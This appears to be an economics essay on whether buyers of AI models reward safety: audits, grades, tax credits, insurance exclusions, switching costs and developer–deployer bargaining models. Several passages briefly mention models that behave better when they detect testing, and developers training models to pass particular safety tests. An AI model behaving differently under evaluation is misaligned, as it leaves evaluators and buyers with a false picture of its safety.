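The effect of a grade also depends on how and where it appears. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports an experiment with the review site Yelp in San Francisco. Posting hygiene scores on the site reduced intended purchases at low-scoring restaurants by 12 per cent compared with other restaurants, and a prominent warning reduced them by a further 9 per cent. Restaurants that received a warning were less likely to receive another.

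### Trust that depends on the regulator

Auditors also need a reason to be thorough. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models users, developers and regulators who copy behaviour that works well for others like them. The regulators, which may be private audit firms, receive funding only when users adopt AI, and enforcing the rules costs them money.

If users adopt AI regardless of who regulates it, a lax regulator earns as much as a strict one and saves the cost of enforcement. Regulators therefore stop enforcing, and developers stop paying for safety, even if the official penalties are severe. Rewarding regulators for each unsafe developer they catch can help for a time. But once developers behave well, regulators have nobody left to catch, so enforcement lapses and unsafe products return.

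The outcome improves when users know each regulator's record and adopt AI only if that record is good. A lax regulator then loses its funding, as a dishonest seller loses its premium in Klein and Leffler's model. In Alalawi and colleagues' simulations, a regulator receives 4 units of funding when users adopt. This conditional trust can produce strict regulation and safe AI when enforcement costs 0.5, but not when it costs 5. At the higher cost, it may also stop people from using AI that would have been worth the risk.

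*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) drops the regulator as a separate player and lets users check developers themselves, at a cost. One kind of user checks every time until the product has been safe three times in a row, then checks only a quarter of the time. The model has three lasting outcomes: unsafe AI that nobody uses, unsafe AI that many people use, and safe AI that many people use. The safe outcome is more likely when penalties exceed the cost of safety and checks are affordable.

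In one set of simulations, cheap checks made developers behave well even though the penalty was only a fifth of the cost of safety. When a check cost an eighth of what a safe product was worth to the user, safety rose and fell in cycles, and when it cost a quarter, most users eventually stopped using AI.

In this model, a buyer can learn from a single check whether the developer is cheating. Checking one answer from a real AI system, however, reveals almost nothing about a failure rate of one in 10,000. A realistic check would be reading a reliable audit, which takes a buyer much less effort than 340,000 uses.

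### What AI buyers can consult in late 2026

The most detailed source is usually a system card, in which the developer describes a new model and the tests run on it. The developer chooses the tests and what to publish, so a hospital can't easily compare two developers' cards. It also can't safely draw conclusions from what a card leaves out. When Maricopa County in Arizona made restaurant grades voluntary, only 58 per cent of inspections led to a posted grade, according to *Incomplete Disclosure* by Bederson, Jin and colleagues. Restaurants with worse results were generally less likely to post their grades, but among those with an A, the best were less likely to post than the weakest.

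Company grades and certificates are easier to use. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, gives AI developers letter grades in its AI Safety Index, based partly on their policies and plans. Companies can also be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. Both can show whether a company takes safety seriously, but a hospital can't learn from them how often a model will give a wrong dose.

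Governments can also test models themselves. Alalawi and colleagues recommend that they build this capacity, and cite Britain's investment in its AI Safety Institute. But a model that behaves better when it detects signs of testing will look safer to evaluators than it is in use.

Outside reviewers sometimes see material that customers can't. In October 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a review of Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning behaviour their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But it called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so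 customers who relied on that version would have overestimated the monitoring.

Developers have an incentive to look safe as cheaply as they can. Suppose an extra point on a safety test is worth 30 cents a unit in sales. A developer can gain the point by making the model safer, for 20 cents a unit, or by training it to do well on that particular test, for 5 cents, so a profit-seeking developer will train for the test. Scores can be misleading even when developers don't do this, because many safety tests largely measure a model's general ability, as Arbel notes. Buyers who reward high scores may be paying for ability they would have bought anyway.

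Audits work better when making the model safe is the easiest way to pass. Unannounced tests help, as long as the model can't detect them. Access to the developer's records of real failures would also help, since an auditor could learn from a day's traffic what a hospital would take months to learn. Customers' data would have to be protected, and the developer might still miss failures or not record them.

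### Paying for certified safety

Governments could reward safety that buyers may not notice or value. Arbel, a law professor, proposes an "AI Safety Usage Credit", a tax reduction for customers who buy certified AI services. It would cover protections such as resistance to misuse, and could apply to foreign developers too. *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (Arbel, 2025) presents an earlier version alongside penalties for dangerous products.

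A credit has a limited effect on buyers who care only about price. Suppose competing developers sell a one-step model for $4.20 and the government pays 10 per cent of the price of any certified model. If certification requires three steps of safety, the certified model sells for $4.60 and costs the buyer $4.14 after the credit, so even these buyers choose it. If certification requires four steps, the certified model costs $4.32 after the credit, so they stay with the one-step model. A 10 per cent credit could therefore raise the number of tasks per failure from 100 to 300, but reaching the hospital's 1,000 would take a larger credit or customers who want safety for themselves.

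Arbel also suggests tax credits for developers' safety research, modelled on the American credit for research into rare diseases. That credit redirected the spending of companies that already had plenty of money. Arbel sees a similar problem at OpenAI, which promised its safety team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured but gave the team only 1 or 2 per cent. Customers had no practical way to check whether the company was keeping its promise.

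Other proposals would give developers with good safety records priority in government procurement and award a presidential medal to a few organisations each year. Arbel thinks prestige is hard to win by deception, but that is doubtful if models can recognise when they are being tested.

Arbel uses the seat belt as an example of safety that eventually sold. Ford offered belts for $9 extra in 1956 and gained little from them, whereas Volvo made a better belt standard in 1959 and built a famous brand on safety. Car buyers could see the belt, but buyers of an AI model can't see its failure rate and have to rely on a certificate. Paying people to buy certified models makes it more profitable for developers to get a certificate without making their models safe.

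Arbel doubts that developers would go to much trouble to misuse modest research subsidies. A credit for customers could be much larger. At 10 per cent, it would come to $1 billion a year on $10 billion of sales. Arbel's 2025 proposal would let the government take back tax benefits if an AI system turned out to endanger the public, which would give developers something to lose. But to find the failures, officials would need the same access to developers' records as a good auditor.

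## Stakes, switching costs and safe alternatives

A hospital that knew every model's failure rate might still not act on this information if an insurer paid for the failures, if switching suppliers cost more than staying, or if no safer model could do the work.

### What a failure costs the buyer

A buyer's willingness to pay for fewer failures equals the reduction in the probability of failure times the loss per failure. Cutting failures from one in 1,000 tasks to one in 10,000 lowers the probability by 0.0009. That improvement is worth about half a cent per task if a failure costs the buyer $5, and $45 per task if a failure costs $50,000.

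Let *L* be the buyer's loss per failure and let *z* count tasks per failure. The expected loss per task is then *L*/*z*, and a buyer who knows the failure rate faces a full cost of *p* + *L*/*z*. A one per cent rise in safety takes about one per cent off *L*/*z*, just as a one per cent price cut takes one per cent off *p*, so

*e_z*/*e_p* = (*L*/*z*)/*p*

Suppose a task costs 20 cents, which is what Anthropic charges for Sonnet 5.5 to read 50,000 tokens and write 10,000. Suppose also that the model fails once in 1,000 tasks, and that buyers cut their use by 1.5 per cent when the full cost rises by one per cent.

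| | Loss of $5 per failure | Loss of $50,000 per failure |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per task | $0.005 | $50.00 |
| Full cost per task | $0.205 | $50.20 |
| Price elasticity, *e_p* | 1.46 | 0.006 |
| Safety elasticity, *e_z* | 0.04 | 1.49 |

The high-stakes buyer uses the model only for tasks worth more than $50.20, and barely notices the 20 cents.

If all of a seller's customers bear the same loss, the Dorfman–Steiner condition, *dz*/*p* = *e_z*/*e_p*, now gives

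*dz* = *L*/*z*

The seller adds safety until it spends as much per task on preventing failures as the remaining failures cost the buyer. Suppose that raising the average number of tasks per failure by 100 adds a twentieth of a cent to the cost of each task. If a failure costs the buyer $5, the seller stops at one failure in 1,000 tasks, where prevention and the remaining failures each cost half a cent per task. If a failure costs $50,000, or 10,000 times as much, the seller makes the model 100 times as safe, with one failure in 100,000 tasks, and each of the two costs is 50 cents per task.

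### Who pays for the failure

*L* includes only the losses that the buyer bears. Suppose a retailer's chatbot gives a customer wrong instructions for connecting a heater, causing a fire that does $50,000 of damage. If the law holds the retailer responsible, *L* is $50,000. If the customer bears the damage, *L* may be little more than lost goodwill.

American law on liability for AI output is unsettled. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (Gertz and Kilcrease, 2026) cites recent legal scholarship on Section 230, the statute that shields websites from liability for what their users post. The statute probably doesn't protect generative AI, because the model produces the content itself. Courts are hearing cases about people who killed themselves or others after intensive exchanges with chatbots. Professional rules are sometimes clearer than liability law. For example, a lawyer who files a brief that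 cites invented cases is responsible to the court for it, regardless of which program wrote it.

Insurance can take the loss away from the buyer again. If the retailer's policy pays everything above the first $5,000, cutting failures from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 is worth $4.50 per task to the retailer instead of $45, and the insurer gains the other $40.50. The retailer recovers its full incentive if the insurer lowers the premium by that amount for the safer model, or if the policy excludes AI failures.

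Insurers have begun to exclude AI losses, which many older liability policies may cover because they don't mention them. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, whose standard wording most American insurers use, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI (Insurance Journal, 2026). The broadest removes a company's general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. The insurer Berkley has an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that cover directors' decisions and professional errors. It applies even when a policyholder fails to notice that someone else's material came from an AI.

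The broadest of the standard exclusions would probably apply to the retailer's fire. Insurance may still cover other losses. The law firm Jones Day (2026) gives the example of a logistics platform failure that disrupts a supply chain, which a cyber or property policy might cover. Hospitals usually insure treatment errors under separate malpractice policies, which the new general liability forms don't change.

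It's too early to say how many buyers have lost their cover. A lawyer who spoke to Insurance Journal in July expected some form of AI exclusion in most kinds of policy, but thought some insurers would charge extra for the risk instead, since broad exclusions make a policy harder to sell. Lawyers at another firm, Fenwick, say that exclusions are so far more common than express cover. Gertz and Kilcrease report that insurers struggle to quantify AI risks and that the market for dedicated AI policies is underdeveloped. An insurer that can't tell a safe model from an unsafe one has no basis for a discount, so for now insurance is more likely to raise demand for safety through exclusions, though these may also persuade some companies to avoid AI.

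### Four markets with different stakes

Gertz and Kilcrease, of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, compare the demand for safety in four markets. They expect companies to want more of it than consumers do, because companies must satisfy regulators and protect their reputations, and their security departments often decide which tools employees may use. People in the industry generally expect companies to become the largest source of revenue, which could lead developers to compete on reliability. But the same caution keeps many companies from using AI. In the Census Bureau surveys they cite, only 18 per cent of American businesses used AI for any business function.

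Consumers bear little of the wider risk and know little about the product. Someone may worry about the theft of their own data without caring whether the same model makes cyberattacks on others easier. Developers funded by advertising also have a reason to maximise the time people spend with a product, whether or not those people benefit.

Governments are probably the most cautious buyers, particularly for military uses, and they bear more of the harm from a catastrophe than any other customer. But a government can also press a developer to remove safeguards, which was the issue in Anthropic's contract dispute with the Pentagon. The fourth market is the developer itself. If a company uses a model only internally, to build its next model or to trade shares, the model has no customers and therefore no safety elasticity.

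These predictions are based on buyers' incentives, and prices on OpenRouter, the marketplace for AI models, don't fit them neatly. Demirer and colleagues found that in late 2025 users there paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for search-engine optimisation but only 16 cents for legal work, even though a legal mistake can cost far more than a badly placed web page. The legal users may have been sorting documents that a lawyer would check later, or they may not have expected to bear the cost of mistakes. The prices may also reflect how capable a model each task needs, so they are weak evidence about demand for safety.

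### What it costs to leave

Suppose a company runs 100,000 tasks a year on a model that fails once in 1,000 tasks. Switching to a model that fails once in 10,000 would cost $500,000 and prevent 90 failures a year. The switch would pay for itself in about six weeks if each failure costs $50,000, but it would take five and a half years if each costs $1,000, and by then newer models will have replaced both.

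Even the high-stakes company may not switch to a model that is only slightly safer. A model that fails once in 1,050 tasks would save it about $240,000 a year, so the company would need two years to recover the cost of switching. A developer with many such customers can let its safety slip a little without losing them, although new customers, who have no switching costs, can still choose a rival.

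Switching costs come partly from integration. *The Inference Bottleneck* describes companies that build a product around one model's features or fine-tune a model on their own data, and then depend on its developer even though others sell similar models. Stored context also raises switching costs, because an assistant with a record of a user's habits and past work is more useful than a new one. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that such records can make leaving harder even as token prices fall. Contracts add to these costs when they commit a customer, such as a hospital, to a minimum payment, because the customer must keep paying for the old model while it uses the new one.

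Lock-in can also weaken a deployer's incentive to monitor for harm. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, model a developer that pays penalties only when there is evidence of harm, and some of that evidence comes from the deployer's monitoring. A deployer that can neither leave nor obtain compensation has little use for evidence, so it monitors less, and the developer then spends less on prevention. In their illustrative example, an AI model has a 60 per cent probability of causing harm if the developer does nothing to prevent it. The probability falls to 37 per cent when lock-in limits the deployer to recovering a tenth of its loss, and to 27 per cent when the deployer can recover half.

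Developers also have more reason to release early when customers rarely switch. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two developers that can each release a product now or test it first. A developer that releases first keeps more than half the market if its product proves safe, partly because customers don't want to start again with a new assistant. Under some conditions, both release early even though they would earn more in total by waiting. When tests reveal little, each may instead hold back to learn from the other's release.

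### Routing and multiple suppliers

A company can make it easier to switch AI providers by placing a layer of software between its own systems and the models. On OpenRouter, a customer changes models by editing one line of code. Large banks have built their own versions. According to *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026), JPMorgan's internal portal serves more than 200,000 employees and can move between outside models, because the bank does not want "to be beholden to any one model provider". Goldman Sachs's assistant works with models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta.

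The same paper reports that only 11 per cent of teams changed provider in a year, while the share of companies using three or more families of models rose from 68 to 81 per cent. These companies can respond more freely than the low switching rate suggests, because a company with three suppliers can move work between them without dropping any. However, a second supplier may be little more than a backup. Demirer and colleagues found that more than half of the firms on Microsoft's Azure service used a single model in a given month in mid-2025. Most of the others used one model for over 90 per cent of their work.

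Individuals find it easier to keep more than one assistant. *Beyond Benchmarks* surveyed 170 active users and found that 82 per cent had at least two assistants, with an average of 2.8.

### How strongly buyers have responded

Customers' response to price is the easiest to measure. Lisk (2026), in *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, grouped models by developer and tier and estimated a price elasticity of 0.78 from August 2025 to February 2026. A different assumption about market size raised the estimate to 1.10. Both figures are close to the estimates of about 1.1 that Demirer and colleagues obtained by comparing hosts of the same model.

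A promotion in the summer of 2026 produced a larger response. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily use of OpenAI's mid-range model, Terra, rose 5.6-fold after its price fell by up to 60 per cent, and that daily use of OpenAI's cheapest model, Luna, rose 13.8-fold after a cut of up to 90 per cent. These increases correspond to elasticities of about 1.9 for Terra and 1.1 for Luna. Some of the growth would have happened anyway, because the models were less than three weeks old, but use of the undiscounted Sol model rose by only 11 per cent. About three quarters of the market share that Terra and Luna gained came from other developers, so most of that gain was due to switching.

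In the six days after the promotion, 32 per cent of customers who had tried the discounted models were still using them. But they were paying less than the original price, because OpenAI had also cut its list prices by 80 per cent for Luna and 20 per cent for Terra (Axios, *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices*, 2026).

Buyers on OpenRouter also respond quickly to ability. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, found that a leading model loses half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its initial growth. Newer models from rivals take about four fifths of the lost share, and price competition explains almost none of the loss. The speed varied by use, with leading models losing half their share in nine weeks in programming and in seven months in role-play, but losing none in translation.

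Buyers on OpenRouter switch to more capable models this quickly, so switching costs can't be what stops them from switching to safer ones. Low stakes and poor information are more likely obstacles there. But Zhang and colleagues point out that OpenRouter's customers are the buyers most able to switch. The data exclude large companies with negotiated contracts, and those that have tested a model within their own systems probably switch more slowly.

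### Whether a safer model can do the job

A buyer will choose a safer model only if avoiding the extra failures is worth more than any ability the buyer gives up. Suppose a coding model saves a software firm $3.00 of work per task and fails once in 1,000 tasks, at a cost of $500 per failure. A rival at the same price fails half as often, which cuts the expected cost of failures from 50 cents to 25 cents per task. The firm will stay with the less safe model if the rival saves only $2.50 of work per task, but will switch if it saves $2.90.

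The buyer can also stop using AI, which is easy for someone who wanted help with a birthday poem but harder for a company that has reorganised its staff around the model. The more companies depend on AI, the less they can punish an industry by leaving when all its products are unsafe.

Open-weight models give customers another option. A hospital that runs one on its own computers can keep patient records in the building and go on using a version it has tested for as long as it likes. No supplier can withdraw that version or raise its price. The option can help even a hospital that never uses it. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* argues that open-weight models put pressure on closed developers mainly because customers could switch to one.

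The number of customers who would leave has changed quickly. Demirer and colleagues estimate that open-weight models were about 90 per cent cheaper in 2025 than closed models with equal test scores. Yet Nagle and Yue (2025) report that most of OpenRouter's traffic went to closed models, at six times the average price. Buyers may have been paying for support, privacy, a trusted name or abilities that the tests missed, and perceived safety could be part of any of these. Lisk found that when a model's price rose, about 15 times as much demand moved to a typical model of the same kind, open or closed, as to one of the other kind. Since then, however, the leading American closed models have lost most of their share of OpenRouter's traffic, and some firms have switched completely. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* cites a report that the start-up Lindy moved all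 its work from Claude to DeepSeek.

Open-weight models also draw away customers who care mainly about price, as Lindy's move illustrates. Anyone with enough technical skill can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model, and a company that hosts one does not have to pay for monitoring. Competition from these models can raise a closed developer's price elasticity without raising its safety elasticity, which makes spending on safety less profitable for the developer. An open-weight model may be safer for a hospital worried about leaked records, even though it may expose the public to more misuse.

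If all the leading models share a flaw, a buyer who suffers from it has nowhere better to go. Choi and colleagues' model shows how much this can matter. Let λ be the chance that any one model is unsafe and ρ the correlation between two developers' risks. Once a buyer learns that one model is unsafe, the chance that the other is unsafe too is

λ + ρ(1 − λ)

With λ at 10 per cent and no correlation, the second model is still 90 per cent likely to be safe after an accident with the first, so switching makes sense. With a correlation of 0.8, it is 82 per cent likely to be unsafe, so customers no longer switch after an accident, and the industry loses only those who give up AI. Choi and colleagues consider such correlation plausible because developers build their models in similar ways. If only one developer repaired the flaw, it could still win its rivals' customers, provided it could convince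 them that the repair worked.

### Four buyers compared

The table gives the direction in which each factor probably pushes the safety elasticity of four buyers. These are judgements about typical cases.

| | Stakes | Switching costs | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hospital** | Up: a wrong dose can injure a patient and lead to a lawsuit | Down: staff must test a new model within the hospital's own systems | Up where staff can do the work without AI, down where they can't |
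| **Bank** | Up: mistakes cost money and attract regulators | Up: a portal with several developers' models makes moving cheap | Up, unless the leading models share the flaw |
| **Software firm** | Up for an agent that can delete clients' data, down for code that the firm tests before use | Up: it can often change models by editing one line | Down if the safer model is worse at programming |
| **Casual chat user** | Down: most mistakes cost a few minutes | Up: most active users already have a second assistant | Up: free rivals exist, and doing without AI is easy |

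One weak factor can cancel the effect of two strong ones. Casual users could leave within minutes but seldom have a reason to, while a hospital with a very good reason to leave may need months. The bank probably has the highest safety elasticity of the four, at least for failures that cost it money, because it can move work to another developer the same day without ending a contract.

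## How deployers pass their demand for safety to developers

A traveller who asks a travel agency's chatbot about cancelling a booking did not choose the model behind it and may not know which company trained it. If the chatbot gives wrong legal advice, the traveller blames the agency. The agency loses money and customers, so it has a reason to pay the developer more for a model that makes fewer mistakes. Economists call this derived demand, meaning that a company values an input for what it adds to the product its own customers buy.

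The developer may receive only part of what safety is worth to the agency, because the agency can do some of the safety work itself and will bargain over the price of the rest.

### Who does which part of the work

In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Benjamin Laufer, who studies AI regulation, gives the example of software that summarises doctors' notes. The developer of the underlying model decides how to train it, what general tests to run, and which safeguards and documentation to provide. The company that makes the software tests the product on clinical material, fine-tunes the model, arranges for people to review its output and watches for errors. The developer can't foresee every clinical use, and the software company can't easily find flaws that come from the model.

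The developer and the deployer can each do some of the same safety work, such as training the model on examples of safe behaviour. The more the developer does, the less the deployer has to add, so each company's effort depends on what it expects from the other.

### One developer and several travel agencies

Tsoy models this relationship with one developer and *m* competing deployers, such as travel agencies. They act in the following order:

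1. The developer decides how much safety data to train its model on.
2. Each agency bargains with the developer over the fee for using the model.
3. Each agency decides how much safety data of its own to add.
4. The agencies compete for customers by deciding how many bookings to handle.

Each company foresees how the others will respond and maximises its own profit. Only the agencies bear the cost of accidents, so the developer invests in safety only because agencies will pay a higher fee for a safer model.

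Each booking costs an agency

*a* + *b*/*N*^β

where *N* is the total amount of safety data behind its chatbot. With unlimited data, the cost would fall to *a*. The rest is the cost of accidents that more data could prevent. The number *b* is the penalty for unsafe behaviour, which is high if accidents bring fines or drive customers away. As before, β describes how easily the model learns.

Let λ be the price of a batch of data, and let *A* be the profit an agency loses for each dollar that its cost per booking rises. The agency's most profitable total is

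*T* = (β*bA*/λ)^(1/(1+β))

If the developer has already supplied part of this, the agency adds only the rest.

Suppose four agencies each handle a million bookings a year. Tsoy measures the similarity of deployers' products on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If the agencies' similarity is two thirds, Tsoy's formulas give an *A* of 1.25 million. If an agency's cost then rises by $1 a booking, it loses $1 million directly and another $250,000 because its rivals expand and push down the price it can charge.

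Suppose also that β is 1, so doubling the data halves the cost of accidents. With a single batch of data, accidents cost $2 a booking, and each batch costs $25,000. The target is then

*T* = √(2 × 1,250,000/25,000) = 10 batches

and accidents cost 20 cents a booking. The tenth batch adds about $28,000 to the agency's profit, which is more than its price. An eleventh would add only about $23,000.

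A higher penalty raises the target, but less than proportionately. If *b* quadrupled to $8, the agency would want twice as much data, and its accident costs would still double to 40 cents a booking.

### Competing on safety

Some of what an agency gains from a safer chatbot comes at its rivals' expense. If one agency cuts its costs by $1 a booking, it gains $1.25 million, but each of its three rivals loses $250,000, so the industry gains only $500,000.

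If the four agencies could agree to maximise their joint profit, each would therefore stop at about 6.3 batches and accept accident costs of 32 cents a booking. Because they compete, each continues to 10 batches. Tsoy finds that competing deployers generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit.

The extra safety isn't wasteful, because lower costs also make holidays cheaper and more plentiful. Once the travellers' gains are counted, the best level in this example is exactly 10 batches. With more agencies or more similar services, competition would push the agencies' target beyond that level too. But the calculation leaves out any harm to travellers that the agencies don't pay for, which could justify more than 10 batches.

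### What the developer gets back

The developer's data is less relevant to travel than the agencies' own, but all the agencies benefit from it. In Tsoy's model, *n* batches from the developer count as *n*^ρ of an agency's own, where ρ is between 0 and 1. Suppose ρ is one half, so 16 of the developer's batches count as 4 of an agency's, and each of the developer's batches costs $6,250. Even without further training, the AI model behaves as if it had one batch.

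If the developer paid for no batches, each agency would buy 9 to reach its target of 10. If the developer pays for 15 batches, bringing its total to 16, each agency needs only 6 and saves $75,000. With equal bargaining power, the developer gets half of that saving, so each agency's fee rises by $37,500. The developer spends $93,750 on the 15 batches and collects an extra $150,000 from the four agencies.

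Going from 16 batches to 64 would cost the developer another $300,000 and save the agencies another $400,000. But the developer would receive only half of that saving, $200,000, so it stops at 16. The agencies would be better off paying for the additional 48 batches together in advance, but in the model they can't, because each negotiates separately and only after the developer has finished training. Tsoy describes this as a collective-action problem.

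The developer's underinvestment here wastes $100,000 but doesn't make the chatbots less safe, because the agencies make up the shortfall. Underinvestment does reduce safety when the agencies add nothing, which can happen when there are many of them. With ten agencies, the developer supplies data equivalent to 8.2 agency batches, while the best level for the agencies, the developer and travellers together would be about 9.7.

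How the developer charges also affects how much it invests in safety. These figures assume that an agency pays the cost of running the model plus a flat fee. If the developer instead earns its profit through a higher price per token, each dollar it collects costs the agency $1.25, because the higher cost per booking also gives rivals an advantage. The developer then gains less from investing, so it stops at about 10 batches instead of 16. Most deployers pay by the token, so the arrangement that encourages less investment is probably more common.

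### When more competition means less safety

Competition makes the agencies invest more than they would by agreement, but reduces each agency's business. In the table, only the number of agencies changes, and the travel market stays the same size. All amounts of data are in agency batches.

| Agencies | Developer's data | Each agency adds | Total | Accident cost per booking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
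| 2 | 2.0 | 9.6 | 11.6 | 17 cents |
| 4 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 | 20 cents |
| 10 | 8.2 | 0 | 8.2 | 24 cents |
| 20 | 8.5 | 0 | 8.5 | 23 cents |

Each agency handles 1.5 million bookings when there are two agencies, but only half a million when there are ten. Cutting accident costs by a cent a booking is worth less to an agency with fewer bookings, so its target falls. The developer's incentive rises, however, because the same data serves more customers. In this example, total safety falls until there are about eight agencies and then slowly rises.

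More similar services have a mixed effect on the target too. They reduce the agencies' profits, which lowers the target, but they also let an agency with lower costs win more business from its rivals, which raises it. For the four agencies, the target falls from 12.6 batches when their services are unrelated to just under 10 when the similarity is 0.78, then rises to only about 10.1 as the services become almost identical.

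An industry with many small, interchangeable deployers may therefore pass on less demand for safety than one with a few large deployers, even if an accident costs deployers in both the same amount per booking.

### What the travel model leaves out

Real deployers can choose between developers. Tsoy argues that this choice would lower fees but leave investment in safety unchanged, because a deployer's alternatives affect how the two sides split the gains, not how much another batch of data is worth. The argument requires some switching cost, so that developers keep a margin to pay for safety data.

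A deployer that uses an open-weight model has to do the extra safety work itself. In the example with four agencies, each would buy 9 batches instead of 6 and end up equally safe. With ten agencies, each would stop at 7.4, compared with the 8.2 it would get from a paid developer.

The model covers frequent, limited errors, such as toxic replies and unqualified advice, whose number falls predictably as training data grows. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, which may not follow this pattern. The formulas are approximations that hold only when accident costs and the savings from using AI are small compared with the deployers' profits.

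An appendix extends the model to include harm to consumers that the deployers don't pay for. Counting this harm can lower the best level of investment. Safety data reduces an agency's costs, so the agency sells more and exposes more people to the harm the data can't prevent. If data can prevent most of the harm, counting it raises the best level instead.

Tsoy assumes that safety training doesn't make a model less useful and that agencies know how much safety data the developer has used. In practice, an agency that can't tell whether the developer used one batch or 16 won't pay more for 16.

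### Rules that change who does the work

A regulator might set a minimum safety level for the agencies' chatbots. In Tsoy's model, a minimum of 9 batches changes nothing, because the agencies already reach 10. A minimum of 12 makes each agency add two batches, and the developer does no less than before. A very strict minimum could lead agencies to give up AI.

If a rule required the developer to supply 64 batches, each agency would cut its own purchases from 6 to 2. The chatbots would be no safer, but the industry would save the $100,000 it now wastes. To improve safety, the rule would have to require more than 100 batches, so that the developer's data alone exceeded the agencies' target.

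Changing who is liable may also have little effect on investment. Tsoy considers a version in which the developer and each agency negotiate the agency's safety work along with the fee. If the law moved part of the existing accident costs to the developer, the developer would charge more, and investment would stay the same.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) finds that a weak rule can reduce safety. In its basic model, one developer and one deployer first agree how to divide the revenue. The developer then brings the product to safety level *x*, and the deployer raises it to *z*. In the simplest example, revenue equals *z*, the developer's work costs *x*² and the deployer's costs (*z* − *x*)², so each additional unit of safety costs a company more than the last.

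Suppose the developer and deployer divide the revenue equally. The deployer improves the product by 0.25, however much the developer has already improved it, because any further improvement would cost the deployer more than its half of the extra revenue. The developer also contributes 0.25, for the same reason. The product reaches 0.5, and each company earns 0.1875.

Now suppose a regulator forbids the deployer to sell a product with a safety level below 0.49. The product already meets this standard, but the developer can now stop doing safety work. The deployer must then raise safety from 0 to 0.49 alone or leave the market, and it complies because it still makes a profit of about 0.005. The developer collects 0.245 and spends nothing, and safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49.

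A lower minimum can do more damage. With a minimum of 0.38, the developer again does nothing, and the deployer stops at 0.38. Any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 backfires in this example. If the developer received only a fifth of the revenue, it would have less to gain from leaving the work to the deployer, and the range would shrink to between 0.45 and 0.5.

Laufer and colleagues prove that a minimum safety level can reduce safety if it applies only to the deployer. For any division of revenue that gives both companies a share, some minimum below the unregulated level has this effect. Strict minimums don't reduce safety. A minimum of 0.6 raises safety to 0.6, although the developer contributes only about 0.05 and the deployer earns nothing.

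Rules for both companies can leave everyone better off. If the developer has to reach a safety level of 0.5 and the deployer a level of 1, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25 instead of 0.1875. An unenforceable promise wouldn't achieve this, because once the developer had reached 0.5, the deployer would earn more by stopping at 0.75, leaving the developer with only 0.125. This may explain why some companies ask for regulation.

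The headline of *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim* (Yildirim, 2026) therefore overstates the result, which applies only to weak rules that target deployers alone. The journal version of the paper, *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation*, also cautions that the results show what can happen and do not measure the effects of any existing regulation.

### Why the models disagree

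The models differ in their assumptions about how a deployer responds when the developer does less safety work. In Tsoy's model, the agencies make up the difference, so they reach 10 batches with or without a weak rule. In Laufer and colleagues' model, an unregulated deployer adds the same 0.25 regardless, so a developer that does less gets a less safe product and earns less revenue. A minimum standard forces the deployer to make up part of the difference, which protects the developer's revenue.

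The two papers also differ in when the companies negotiate. In Laufer and colleagues' paper, the companies divide the revenue before anyone starts work, so a developer that does nothing keeps its full share. In Tsoy's, agencies negotiate after the developer has trained the model, and they pay the developer less if it has done less. Tsoy attributes the backfiring partly to the lack of an explicit bargaining process, but Laufer and colleagues do include bargaining, at an earlier stage.

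A deployer probably finds it increasingly difficult to correct flaws in someone else's model, as Laufer and colleagues' rising costs imply. But Tsoy's order of events is more realistic, because most deployers pay a price per token for a model that already exists. A developer that sells one model to many industries would also have little reason to make it less safe just because clinics faced a new rule. Such a rule seems most likely to backfire when a developer builds a model for a single regulated industry and receives a fixed share of the revenue.

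Both models assume that deployers can only make a product safer. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) points out that companies that fine-tune a model can also weaken its safeguards or make it more capable of causing harm. Rules that apply only to the original developer may then be ineffective. Even if the developer had to supply 64 batches of safety data, an agency could undo some of the benefit when it fine-tunes the chatbot to sell more holidays.

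## How AI buyers have responded to safety

There appears to be no published estimate of *e_z* for any AI model. An estimate would need sales figures for products that differ in little besides how often they fail, and developers don't publish such figures. Researchers have instead asked people what they would pay for privacy or a safety label. App and card data also show how customers behaved after public disputes.

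### What users say they would pay

Most surveys find a great deal of concern about AI safety. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that citizens in seven countries generally put safety before innovation, especially those who see AI as risky and important to their own lives. But they were judging government policy, so they didn't have to pay for the safety they favoured. In a survey commissioned by Usercentrics, which sells privacy software, 52 per cent of consumers said they would pay more for brands that are open about how they use AI with customers' data, and the average premium was 7 per cent, according to Bernama's *Usercentrics*.

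Choice experiments are more informative because people have to give something up. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026. Each made six choices between two invented subscription plans, with the option of taking neither. The plans varied at random in monthly price, whether people reviewed conversations, whether the developer trained its models on those conversations, and whether answers contained sponsored content. Zou used the choices to calculate the price change that would offset each feature. Respondents valued avoiding human review at $11.20 a month, avoiding sponsored answers at $6.46 and avoiding training at $2.97.

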